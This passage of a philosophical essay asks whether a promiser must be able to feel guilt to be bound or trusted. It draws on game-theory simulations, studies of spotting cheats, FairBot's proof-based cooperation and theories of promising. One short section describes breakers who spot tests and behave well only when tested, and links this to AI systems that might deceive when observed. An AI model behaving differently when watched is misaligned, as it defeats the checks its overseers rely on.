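Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated guilt in a population of players who meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, cooperating takes 1 point from a player's score and gives his partner 2 points in some simulations and 4 in others. Defecting itself deducts nothing. Players tend to copy strategies that score well, so those strategies spread. "Guilt" in this model is a deduction from a player's score after he defects, and the simulated players feel nothing.

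The model treats paying this cost and changing one's behaviour as separate matters. It also distinguishes non-social guilt, which follows any defection, from social guilt, which a player doesn't have towards a partner who defects without guilt. Social players pay an extra cost for keeping track of their partners. This gives six strategies:

| Strategy | How it plays | When it pays for guilt |
|---|---|---|
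| Unemotional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
| Unemotional defector | Always defects | Never |
| Guilty defector, non-social | Always defects | After every defection |
| Guilty defector, social | Always defects | After defecting, unless the partner defects without guilt |
| Reformer, non-social | Defects once, then cooperates | After the first defection |
| Reformer, social | Defects once, then cooperates, but keeps defecting on partners who defect without guilt | After the first defection, unless the partner defects without guilt |

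B is a guilty defector if he cheats even though he would pay $3 to avoid the guilt. He bears that cost every time he cheats, and his partner gets nothing from it.

Let *g* be the cost of guilt and *h* the extra cost of being social. Cimpeanu and colleagues work out when one strategy has the advantage over another, in the sense that a single newcomer using it is more likely to take over a population of the other than the reverse. With ten rounds and a benefit of 2, their conditions say that social reformers have the advantage over

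- social guilty defectors if *g* + *h* > 1,
- non-social guilty defectors if 9*g* − *h* > 9,
- unemotional defectors if *g* + 11*h* < 9,
- unemotional cooperators if *g* + *h* < 1.

If *h* is 0.1, social reformers have the advantage over every kind of defector when *g* is between about 1.01 and 7.9. When guilt reduces a player's payoff much less than cooperating does, the player does better by feeling guilty and continuing to defect. If guilt reduces the payoff too much, the reformers lose more from guilt over their first defection than they gain by cooperating with each other afterwards.

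Within that range, however, unemotional cooperators do better than the reformers, because guilt never reduces their payoffs. Unemotional defectors then exploit the cooperators. In a population of 100 where everyone can meet everyone, social guilt therefore did best when it reduced a player's payoff by about as much as cooperating did, and only if keeping track of partners reduced it very little. When guilt reduced payoffs by more than that, unemotional defectors took over. Non-social reformers never spread in this population, because they kept cooperating with players who cheated them.

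Guilt-prone players did better when they met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 players with four neighbours each, social reformers dominated at guilt costs from about 1 to 8 when the benefit was 2 and *h* was at most 0.1. When the benefit was 4, unemotional cooperators dominated over a wide range of guilt costs, and social reformers dominated only when the guilt cost was high enough. Non-social reformers survived in some of these simulations, and they became common in networks of 1,000 players where a few had very many connections and the benefit was 4. Cimpeanu and colleagues explain this by clustering, since a reformer surrounded by cooperative neighbours meets fewer cheats.

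These results show that a guilt cost can help cooperation spread, but not that cooperation needs one. The unemotional cooperators did well on the grid without any guilt. They failed in the fully mixed population because they cooperated with everybody, including cheats, not because they were unreliable. The model has no unemotional player who watches his partners and cooperates only with those who deserve it, so we can't tell from it whether guilt would do better than choosing partners carefully.

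### When nobody makes mistakes

Cimpeanu and colleagues mention another possible player, an emotional cooperator who would feel guilty if he defected but never does. They leave him out because he is equivalent to the unemotional cooperator. A player's guilt starts at zero and rises only when he defects, so the emotional cooperator's guilt stays at zero and never lowers his score or changes his behaviour. He therefore makes the same moves and gets the same score as the unemotional cooperator against every opponent. Since players copy one another based on scores, neither has an advantage over the other in the model.

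The ordinary B and the Vulcan are in the same position if both always roll. A conscience therefore adds nothing further if a player already behaves honestly every time. In the model, the emotional cooperator cooperates by assumption, but a real person may be honest precisely because he is prone to guilt.

### After an accidental breach

Someone who intends to keep a promise may still forget the date or miss a train, and the promisee may not be able to tell this from cheating. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, study what guilt could add in such cases. Their players also repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the main simulations, an encounter lasts 20 rounds on average, and each player does the opposite of what he intended 1%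 of the time.

Even this small error rate is a serious problem for players who never forgive. A "grim trigger" player cooperates until their partner defects, then defects for the rest of the encounter. If two such players meet for 20 rounds, the chance that an accidental defection ends their cooperation is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Guilt-prone players avoid this. They play like grim triggers, except that they apologise after defecting and go back to cooperating with anyone who apologises to them. This exposes them to fakers, who always defect and always apologise. Rosenstock and O'Connor consider two defences, which can work together. Partners may see through some fake apologies, or apologising may lower the apologiser's payoff.

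A cost deters fakers because an apology is worth more to an honest player. If he is forgiven, he gets 2 instead of 1 in each later round, a gain of about 19 over the average of 19 rounds still to come, ignoring further accidents. A faker gets 3 instead of 1 in the next round, a gain of 2, and then has to apologise again. But the cost also burdens honest players, so a higher cost is not always better. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt-prone players took over from the widest range of starting populations if an apology cost 0.4. When fakes worked 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes worked less often than that, any cost only held the guilt-prone players back. A population of defectors could resist them no matter how much an apology cost.

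Rosenstock and O'Connor say that "guilt-prone" in their model describes a pattern of behaviour, and that the model doesn't show guilt is necessary. Giraffes evolved long necks that let them reach trees, but they could have evolved another way to eat. The model does show how a tendency to make amends can be a net benefit to those who have it. There is also some evidence that felt guilt produces this tendency in people. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which making people feel guilty led previously uncooperative players to cooperate more.

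Not every painful feeling has this effect. Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which moves people to repair what they did, from shame, which moves them to hide. Kurth criticises one account of how guilt evolved for not distinguishing the two. The difference matters to a promisee because a promiser who avoids her out of shame may suffer as much as one who apologises and compensates her, but he is much less use to her.

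An unfeeling promiser could make the same repair by following a rule. Suppose B always means to roll but presses the wrong button one time in five. Trusting him is then worth $8 to A on average. If he hands over the $4 he gains from each accident, trusting him is worth $8.80, and he ends up with the same $10 as when he rolls. The ordinary person might do this out of guilt, the zombie because of an unfelt state that has the same effects as guilt, and the Vulcan because he thinks he owes it. The Vulcan may find it harder to convince A that it was an accident, though. If she forgives people partly because they look sorry, she may mistake an honest Vulcan for a faker, and he may have to pay more than $4 before she will trust him again.

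## How can the other side tell that a promiser is bound?

The honest Vulcan who can't look sorry shows that a reliable promiser may still not be believed. A has to choose before B does, so she can act only on what she can find out about him. If she can't tell a B who will keep his word from one who won't, she has to treat them alike, and having a conscience doesn't make B any more trusted. Gauthier's constrained maximizers have the same problem, since they do well only if other people can partly see what they are like.

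### How good must A's judgement be?

Call a B who will roll a keeper and a B who will cheat a breaker. As before, let *t* be the chance that A trusts a keeper and *u* the chance that she trusts a breaker. A keeper averages 5 + 5*t* and a breaker averages 5 + 9*u*, so keeping promises pays if

5*t* > 9*u*.

| Chance that A trusts a keeper | Keeper's average | Keeping pays if she trusts breakers less than |
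|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | 56% of the time |
| 90% | $9.50 | 50% of the time |
| 70% | $8.50 | 39% of the time |
| 50% | $7.50 | 28% of the time |

The more B gets without A's trust, the more accurately A must tell keepers from breakers. In the version of the game where each player gets 7 if A stays out, her trust adds 3 to a keeper's payoff and 7 to a breaker's. If she trusts 90% of keepers, she must trust fewer than 39% of breakers for keepers to do better on average.

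A can benefit from judging who will keep a promise even if her judgement isn't accurate enough for keepers to earn more than breakers. Suppose half of all promisers are keepers, and she trusts 90% of the keepers and 55% of the breakers. Of the people she trusts, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55) = 62% will roll, so trusting them is worth about $6.20 to her, compared with $5 for staying out. Their promises are credible, but breakers average $9.95 and keepers $9.50. If people copy whoever earns more, keepers will become rarer, and eventually, with the same judgement, she will do worse by trusting the people she picks than by staying out.

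### Can people spot a cheat?

Frank and Hirshleifer thought visible emotion would give A the evidence she needs. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, add that emotional displays are mostly involuntary and that a highly expressive manner is hard to imitate. If so, people should be able to tell who will cheat them.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested whether people can predict who will cooperate. Their 99 students talked in groups of three for half an hour, then each played a prisoner's dilemma with the other two and predicted their choices. The students knew the game was coming, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy. The students' predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled this experiment with five similar ones, three of them their own. The odds that a player predicted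 cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the six studies found no ability to predict, and players generally expected more cooperation than occurred.

The analysis leaves out players who announced that they would defect. Their partners believed them and were right in every known case, because someone who plans to cooperate has no reason to announce a defection.

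An odds ratio of 2.19 would not make honesty pay in most versions of the trust game. If A trusted half the breakers, she would trust about 69% of the keepers, who would average $8.43 while the breakers averaged $9.50. For keepers to earn as much as breakers, she would have to trust 90% of them, which requires a ratio of 9. With a ratio of 2.19, keeping pays only if she trusts fewer than about 18% of breakers, and she would then also turn away at least two thirds of keepers. The comparison is rough, since predicting a choice in a prisoner's dilemma isn't the same as risking money on a promise, but the gap between 2.19 and 9 is large.

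Other experiments are even less encouraging. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), students who talked without knowing that a game would follow could not predict one another's choices better than chance. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, players who could refuse a partner refused would-be cooperators more often than would-be defectors. The defectors seem to have been better at appearing honest than the other players were at detecting them.

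People can tell little from a face alone about whether someone will cooperate. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed 94 players just before they chose "Split" or "Take All". Two players who both split got $5 each, one who took all from a splitter got $10, and two who both took all got nothing. They then paid 422 people online to guess the players' choices. Those who saw a video did no better than those who saw a photograph, and neither group did better than people who knew only whether the player was a man or a woman. The clips were silent and lasted two or three seconds, so viewers had little to go on. But in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) also found that photographs had limited value for predicting cooperation.

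These experiments mostly concern strangers, whereas Frank's readers were thinking of a friend who would return their envelope. Sparks and colleagues also looked at the few players who already knew each other. In one study these players predicted perfectly, and in another they were right 70% of the time, when chance would have given 74.5%. Both groups were too small to show whether friends predict better than strangers.

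The successful predictions don't show that players relied on signs of emotion. In half an hour people can exchange promises, opinions and jokes, and a player might judge his partners by what they say about money. The poor predictions show that a stranger has trouble telling whether guilt will bind someone, not that guilt fails to bind people.

### What is a blush evidence of?

Frank's 1987 paper opens with the example of blushing, which can expose a lie and embarrass the liar. He argued that being known as someone who blushes can still be an advantage. Suppose A knows that B blushes at 80% of his lies and 10% of his true statements, and at first she thinks he is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth. If he promises to roll and doesn't blush, the chance that he means it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If he were someone who never blushed, her estimate would stay at 50%. The tendency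 to blush therefore helps an honest B mainly when he makes a promise without blushing.

But the blush is evidence only of what B intends as he speaks. If he means his promise but gives in when he sees the $14, A will be fooled, just as the driver who could detect lies in the desert would be. To infer anything about that later choice from the blush, she has to assume that someone who is uncomfortable lying would also be uncomfortable cheating, and that the discomfort would stop him.

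When B breaks a promise and then shows remorse, A faces a similar problem. A has to infer from the show of remorse that B feels guilty, and from the guilt that B will behave better next time. Schniter and Sheremeta's experiment gives evidence on both inferences.

In one experiment, 229 pairs of participants, A and B, played a trust game. B promised to return some amount up to $20. If A then gave up a sure $5, B received $20 and decided how much to return. A took the risk in 191 pairs, and in 36 of those B returned less than promised. Everyone then rated their own emotions. The players learned only afterwards that they would play again with the same partner, and that B could first send a message in his own words.

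The first inference held up. B's who reported more guilt were more likely to apologise, even after accounting for how far they had fallen short. A's were also more likely to trust again after an apology, though any message with some content had this effect.

The evidence for the second inference was weaker. Among the 36 promise-breakers, guilt did not significantly predict how the second return compared with the second promise, but each extra dollar by which a B fell short in the first game predicted a shortfall about 77 cents larger in the second. Among the 155 who had kept their first promise, those who reported more shame returned less in the second game. Most of them reported almost no shame, though, so a few people could account for that result.

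Thirty-six people are too few to rule out a useful effect of guilt, and the estimate did point towards guilty promise-breakers doing better. But an A who forgave B because he sounded sorry was relying on a link the experiment couldn't confirm. The size of his shortfall, which she already knew, was a better guide.

Schniter and Sheremeta also suggest that a message that costs nothing to send can be reliable if people punish those who misuse it, by damaging their reputation or refusing to deal with them. The threat of punishment gives A a reason to take B's apology seriously without knowing what B feels. But it works only if someone can catch B misusing the message, which the die in the original trust game prevents.

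### When breakers learn to blush

Suppose a sign works well at first, so that A trusts 90% of keepers and only 20% of breakers. Then some breakers learn to imitate it perfectly, and she trusts 90% of them too. If *f* is the share of breakers who can do this, she trusts a breaker with probability 0.2 + 0.7*f*. This reaches 50% when *f* is three sevenths, or about 43%. Above that share, a promiser does better by cheating than by being honest.

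Promise-keepers' feelings are as real and as binding as before, but the sign has lost most of its value because other people can produce it without being bound.

Biologists call this the green-beard problem. Schniter and Shields retell a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them cooperate with anyone else who has one. The carriers do well until someone appears who has the beard but doesn't cooperate.

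A blush would be a better sign than a beard if people can't blush at will. It would protect A because it is hard to fake and connected to honesty, so a painless mark that appeared on the foreheads of liars would serve her just as well. The zombie that works exactly like an ordinary person would blush whenever that person did, so A could learn about B's mechanism from a blush that nobody could fake, but not whether he felt anything.

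### Records and tests

Schniter and Shields cite Price's suggestion that the most dependable sign of a cooperator is a history of cooperating. Their experiment supports this. Raters guessed every player's first choice, saw what the players and their partners had done, and then guessed the second choice. Every group of raters was more accurate the second time. Raters who could see the players' faces did slightly better on the second choice than raters who couldn't.

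A good record is still far from a guarantee. The share of players who split the money fell from 74.5% in the first round to 53.2% in the second, so at least a fifth of all players switched from splitting to taking everything. Some were probably reacting to a partner who had taken everything. A therefore has to ask what led B to behave well before, and whether it will also be present when he deals with her.

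A may also find that he has never faced a temptation like the one she is about to give him. She could test him, for instance by leaving money where he could take it without apparent risk. Suppose a keeper resists each temptation 98% of the time and a breaker resists half the time. If A tests each person five times and trusts only those who pass every test, she will trust 90% of keepers and 3% of breakers. This is far more accurate than anyone has been when judging by faces.

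This depends on B not recognising the tests. If breakers spot four tests in five and behave perfectly in those, they pass each test 90% of the time and all five 59% of the time. That is too often for honesty to be worthwhile, even though A has run the same tests. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It web page by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a used car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who look gullible. His excellent record with mechanics would not help anyone who couldn't tell a good car from a bad one.

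Tests are also limited by what A can afford to lose. She can leave $20 on a table and see whether B takes it, but she can't learn from that whether B would betray her for a million.

### Reading the decision process

A wouldn't need signs or tests if she could read how B decides and work out what he will do. Nobody can do this with another person, but programs can read each other's source code, and game theorists have studied what happens when they do so before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

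A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies then cooperate, and no other program can exploit them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision.

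*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a program, FairBot, that avoids both problems. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because programs can be coded as numbers.

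It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A result called Löb's theorem settles the matter. It says that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, runs as follows:

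1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. It contains a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. Each FairBot is looking for a proof that the other cooperates. It would find one and cooperate, so S would be true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof of S, then S is true.
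5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove S.
6. Each FairBot therefore finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The same reasoning doesn't lead them to defect, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and has no rule about proofs of defection. The two programs needn't be copies or even written in the same language. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the pair as an equilibrium. A player who replaced his FairBot with a program that defected would get 1 instead of 2, because the other FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and defect as well.

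FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but it exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally. Such a partner is therefore safe only for a promisee who checks.

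The trust game is simpler because B chooses after he knows whether A has trusted him. A only has to read his code and see that it rolls whenever she trusts him. Löb's theorem is needed when both sides choose at the same time and each makes its choice depend on the other's.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes that each program has access to the other's true source code. If B can show A one program and run another, or rewrite the program before his turn, reading it doesn't tell her what he will do. The programs also need enough time to search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a version of FairBot that checks proofs only up to a fixed length will still cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough, but the search might take impossibly long. FairBot also requires proof, so it defects against a cooperative program if it can't prove that the program will cooperate.

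Barasz and colleagues say their results show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. They also deny that the results have direct implications for people. People sometimes read each other impressively well, but this is very different from reading source code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, likewise calls the theorem a proof of concept. It reports that researchers have since expressed this kind of game in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and built a system that automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

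The result is still useful here because FairBot has no conscience and faces no penalty for defecting, yet another program can verify the rule it follows. This is a clear case, at least in theory, of strong evidence of reliability that doesn't involve feeling. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that even if an AI system had really bound itself, people who couldn't distinguish it from one that was lying or mistaken would have no good reason to rely on it. Whether anyone can inspect present systems well enough is a separate question.

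### Guilt as one sign among several

A never observes B's guilt directly. She sees him blush or reads his apology, and has to infer both the feeling and its effect on what he will do. If she could read his whole decision process and see that it leads him to roll, learning that one of the steps hurts would not change her estimate. For A, then, guilt is one sign among several of what B will do, and it seems fairly weak when B is a stranger.

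Felt cost has an advantage when a promise has no precedent. B may have turned down $4 several times, but A can't tell from that how he would treat a promise to keep her secret after her death. If she knows that he feels terrible whenever he lets people down, she has some reason to expect him to keep new kinds of promises too. An unfelt penalty could cover just as many cases, but she would have to test or inspect it to find out which ones.

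She can take this shortcut with guilt because she has felt it. She knows roughly what triggers it and how hard it is to ignore, and she assumes that B is much like her. That assumption is less reliable the more a promiser differs from her. If the Vulcan blushed, she would have to learn what makes Vulcans blush before she could infer anything from it.

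## Must a promiser be able to suffer for breaking its word?

So far A has needed only a good estimate of what B will do, but B can give her one without promising anything. Suppose he remarks that he always rolls dice when he gets the chance, and his record confirms it. A can sensibly rely on him. If he takes the $14 this time, her prediction was wrong, but he hasn't broken his word because he never gave it. A swindler who says "I promise to roll" has promised, so he owes it to her to roll, even though she would be foolish to rely on him.

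So whether people can rely on an announcement is one question, and whether it is a promise is another.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier drew a related distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People rely on many things they don't trust, such as ladders and alarm clocks. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one morning, they might be disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Someone they trusted could betray them, which is worse than disappointing them.

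Suppose Kant had promised a neighbour that he would walk past her window at half past three, so that she would know when to take her medicine. If he overslept, she could ask him where he had been and expect an apology, and perhaps some effort to make up for it. He would be answerable to her, meaning that it would be fitting for her to complain, blame him or demand that he make amends.

By Baier's standard, the trust game is misnamed, because A needs only to rely on B. She loses the same amount whether he betrays her or just acts differently than she predicted. The phenomenal reading could therefore still be right about promises even if it is wrong about reliance, since perhaps only a being that can suffer can betray anyone.

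### What creates the obligation?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), promissory obligations are unusual. A promiser owes performance to a particular person rather than to everyone, takes on the obligation voluntarily, and seems to create it just by speaking. David Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which require different things of the promiser.

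On convention theories, promising is a useful social practice, and people who use it must follow its rules. John Rawls's central rule is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless certain excuses apply. Rawls thinks people who choose to take advantage of a just practice must do their part in it, so a passenger who promises to pay and then runs off is a free rider. To be bound in this way, a promiser must be able to use the practice, benefit from it and follow its rules, as a company does when it borrows money.

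Thomas Hobbes's theory comes closer to requiring a felt cost. He thought passion often overwhelms reason, so promises are safe only where people fear a sovereign who punishes those who break them. But fear matters in this theory because it changes what people do. A company that pays its debts to avoid a fine behaves as Hobbes wanted without being afraid.

T. M. Scanlon objects that strangers can make promises without sharing any practice. He imagines two hunters from different societies on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's lost weapon at his feet. They can bind themselves to return the weapons. He also thinks a broken promise mainly wrongs the promisee rather than everyone who benefits from the practice.

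Scanlon's own theory is based on expectations. Roughly, if B deliberately assures A that he will do something, knowing that she wants the assurance, and both understand what he is doing, he must do it unless she releases him or he has a special justification for not doing it. These conditions concern what A and B know, want and intend. When expectation theories mention suffering, it is usually the promisee's. Utilitarians, for example, point out that disappointing people hurts them. A promiser could cause that pain without being able to feel any.

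Scanlon also discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. He can still make a promise, though not a credible one, and most people would say he should keep it. That is awkward for a theory that bases the obligation on the expectations he raises. Some philosophers answer that a promise binds because it invites trust, whether or not the promisee trusts the promiser.

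A promise can also be seen as a transfer. Hobbes defined a contract as a mutual transfer of rights, and a promiser seems to give the promisee a right to his performance, which she can insist on or waive. On a related view, people have a "normative power" to bind themselves directly, without relying on a practice or anyone's expectations. David Owens explains this power by our interest in having some authority over what others do, which a promise gives to the promisee. His explanation doesn't depend on the promiser's feelings. Seana Shiffrin appeals to our interest in forming intimate relationships, and someone might argue that an unfeeling being can't have that interest, but people also make binding promises to banks, with which they have no intimate relationship.

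The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer group of theories that start from dealings between two people. Stephen Darwall begins with the authority people have to make claims and demands on one another. Margaret Gilbert begins with joint commitments. Two parties create a joint commitment by making plain to each other that they are willing, and each is then entitled to demand that the other perform. On these theories, a promiser must be the kind of being one can sensibly make demands of.

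None of these theories lists a capacity to suffer as a condition for promising. But they generally assume that a promiser can form intentions, understand what it has committed to, and treat its promise as a reason to act. If only beings with feelings can do these things, the theories indirectly require feeling.

### Why Véliz thinks accountability needs feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that only beings with feelings can act for moral reasons. A moral zombie is a philosophical zombie that gives to charity, betrays its friends and otherwise does what moral agents do. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the work they do, such as choosing job candidates. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

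1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to that agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. Such a being therefore can't act for moral reasons, and it isn't accountable for what it does.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. In Véliz's view, the robot is following an instruction, and the woman's aching arms are not a reason for it to help, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Its "values" are just items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

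In the trust game, an unfeeling B's promise would be one more item on such a list. The number beside it might be high enough to make him roll every time, but on this view he wouldn't be honouring his word, and if he cheated, A couldn't rightly blame him. Véliz says that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", since locking it in a cell takes away nothing it values. She also worries that people who blame a machine will overlook whoever designed, deployed and failed to supervise it.

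Véliz's condition requires the capacity for pleasure and pain, not just consciousness, so it excludes the Vulcan as well as the zombie. But in another way it demands less than the phenomenal reading. Someone who had suffered toothache and enjoyed the sun but had never felt guilt would meet it, so he could be accountable for a broken promise without being able to suffer for breaking it.

Véliz adds that guilt and other moral emotions might be necessary, and she cites Neil Levy's argument that psychopaths should not count as full moral agents. This stronger claim is hard to apply to promises. If a psychopath borrows $1,000 from a friend and promises to repay it, he owes the money, and the friend can reasonably complain if he doesn't get it back.

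### Semler's reply

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) considers four abilities that a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. She argues that an agent could have all four without having any experiences.

Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not either. If a state counts as a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action, an unfeeling agent can want other people to do well and act on that desire. Their welfare would then matter to the agent in the sense that it acts for their sake, which challenges step 3 of Véliz's argument.

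Semler also considers whether the concept of a promise includes what it feels like to be committed or to have someone break a promise to you. These experiences may enrich the concept, but Semler thinks a person could have it without them.

Véliz thinks that people who know what some pain is like can sympathise with pains they have never felt. A person who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler doubts that this basic acquaintance with pain explains much. Being sad now and then doesn't teach someone what depression is like. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. They need to know that the octopus suffers and why that counts against hurting it, and an unfeeling agent could know both.

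The octopus example isn't decisive, because everyone who has reasoned about octopuses has felt pain. Semler acknowledges that her examples involve conscious people and that no unfeeling moral agent exists to settle the matter.

Her case is stronger for promises than for cruelty, though, because a person can break a promise without hurting anyone. Philosophers have long discussed a promise made to a man on a desert island who then dies. He can't be disappointed, and nobody else knows about the promise. If breaking it would still be wrong, knowing what pain feels like doesn't explain why. The promiser needs to understand that the man asked for his word, received it and never released him from it, and having felt pain doesn't seem to help with that.

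### What a promisee can demand

Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone, knows this was wrong, can explain why, and offers the victim compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know what being injured feels like. She accepts that this won't persuade philosophers whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place. Some responses would be out of place, such as praise meant to make the zombie happy.

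A promiser needs different things to answer a complaint, repair a loss and respond to blame. If A complains that B cheated her, B has to be able to understand and reply. If she wants the $10 she lost on average, he has to have something to give her. If she wants him to feel as bad as she does, he has to have feelings.

Friends often do want remorse from someone who breaks a promise to them. If a friend forgets her birthday dinner, a person wants him to be sorry, not just to reimburse her taxi fare. Véliz's view is most convincing here, because an unfeeling friend could never give her that. But she knows that he has broken his promise before she finds out whether he is sorry. His remorse affects whether she forgives him, but he had promised to come either way.

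### Measuring commitment by what an agent does

Even if Semler is right, A still needs to tell whether an unfeeling B takes its own promise seriously. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a behavioural test. He begins with the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's distinction between being committed to a norm and tending to follow it. A committed person sometimes falls short, but is then ready to criticise himself or accept criticism, and to try to do better.

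The test for commitment is to change an agent's circumstances and see how it responds, for example by giving it less time, less memory or misleading information, or by removing one of its limits. A committed agent changes its approach so that it still does as well as its new limits allow. Fleig-Goldstein calls this capacity meta-reflection and argues that an agent has a commitment if and only if it has this capacity.

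The conditions under which an agent stops doing its best show how strong its commitment is. One vegan eats meat when he is very hungry and can find nothing else, or when refusing would be impolite. Another gives in only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three are committed to some degree. One agent is more committed than another if it gives up under only some of the conditions that make the other give up.

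Suppose Dora breaks promises only when someone offers her $100, Ed only when he is tired, and Fay in either case. Dora and Ed are both more committed than Fay, but the test can't rank Dora against Ed because it provides no general way to compare money with tiredness. The test can still distinguish weakness from a belief in exceptions. Two people might accept a large bribe to break a promise, one because he gives in to temptation and the other because he thinks promises lapse when enough money is involved. If both became better at resisting temptation, only the first would start refusing bribes.

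Fleig-Goldstein also sorts failures by their causes. A driver who misses a speed limit sign because another car is overtaking him dangerously has an excuse. If he misses it because he is upset about work, he deserves a ticket, but people can forgive him. If he repeatedly drives drunk, he should lose his licence, because he has shown he isn't a competent driver. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that a failure's category depends mainly on what the agent could reasonably improve. One could sort broken promises the same way, by whether the promiser's train broke down, he forgot, or he can never keep track of what he has promised.

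None of this refers to what the agent feels. Fleig-Goldstein mentions image generators that drew an elephant when a user asked for a room without one, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another elephant (newer ones handle such requests better). The apology was worthless because the program didn't change its behaviour, and feeling ashamed would not have made the apology any better.

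The proposal has a gap when applied to promises. The tester can choose any goal, from recycling to winning at chess, so the test might show that B is committed to rolling the die without showing that he is committed to A. More tests could help. If B rolls because he promised A, he should feel free to stop once she releases him. If something prevents him from rolling, he should look for another way to make it up to her.

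Fleig-Goldstein's first sketch of the theory also says that a system that violates a norm it was never committed to is incompetent, and so not accountable. Taken literally, this would excuse a swindler who never meant to keep his word. Later in the paper, he requires only the capacity for such commitments for accountability, and a swindler presumably has that capacity. The later version is better because promisees have more reason to blame a swindler than anyone else.

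### Firms and states

Some promisers have no feelings of their own. A company that issues a ten-year bond promises to repay the money, and it still owes that money even if everyone who approved the bond has left by the time it falls due. Bondholders can complain, and a court can order the company to pay. The company can also apologise and change how it operates, and if it behaves badly enough, a regulator may withdraw its licence. States also make promises, in bonds and treaties, and a state that breaks them may lose access to credit or treaty rights.

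An obvious objection is that the people in a corporation have feelings. Directors fear for their jobs, shareholders hate losing money, and someone has to read the complaint and approve the payment. Semler notes that defenders of a consciousness requirement can say that a corporation's moral agency depends on its conscious members. One might go further and say that a company's promise is just shorthand for its members' promises.

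A company's bond isn't shorthand for a promise by the people in the company. An employee who joined in the bond's ninth year promised the bondholders nothing, and they can't normally collect the debt from her. The suffering may also fall on the wrong people. If the company defaults, a shareholder who bought in last week may lose a great deal while the retired director who decided on the borrowing is unaffected. If an answerable promiser had to suffer for its own breach, this would be a serious defect in the bondholders' claim. In practice, they need the company to have assets and the prospect of losing those assets to influence its decisions.

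The objection is right that a company responds to losses because people in it care about money, their jobs or its good name. Firms and states show that the promiser itself needn't suffer, but they don't show that promises could work in an organisation where nobody felt anything. Semler's argument avoids this difficulty because it doesn't rely on corporations.

### A corporation run by AI systems

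In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an organisation that would come closer to that case. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it.

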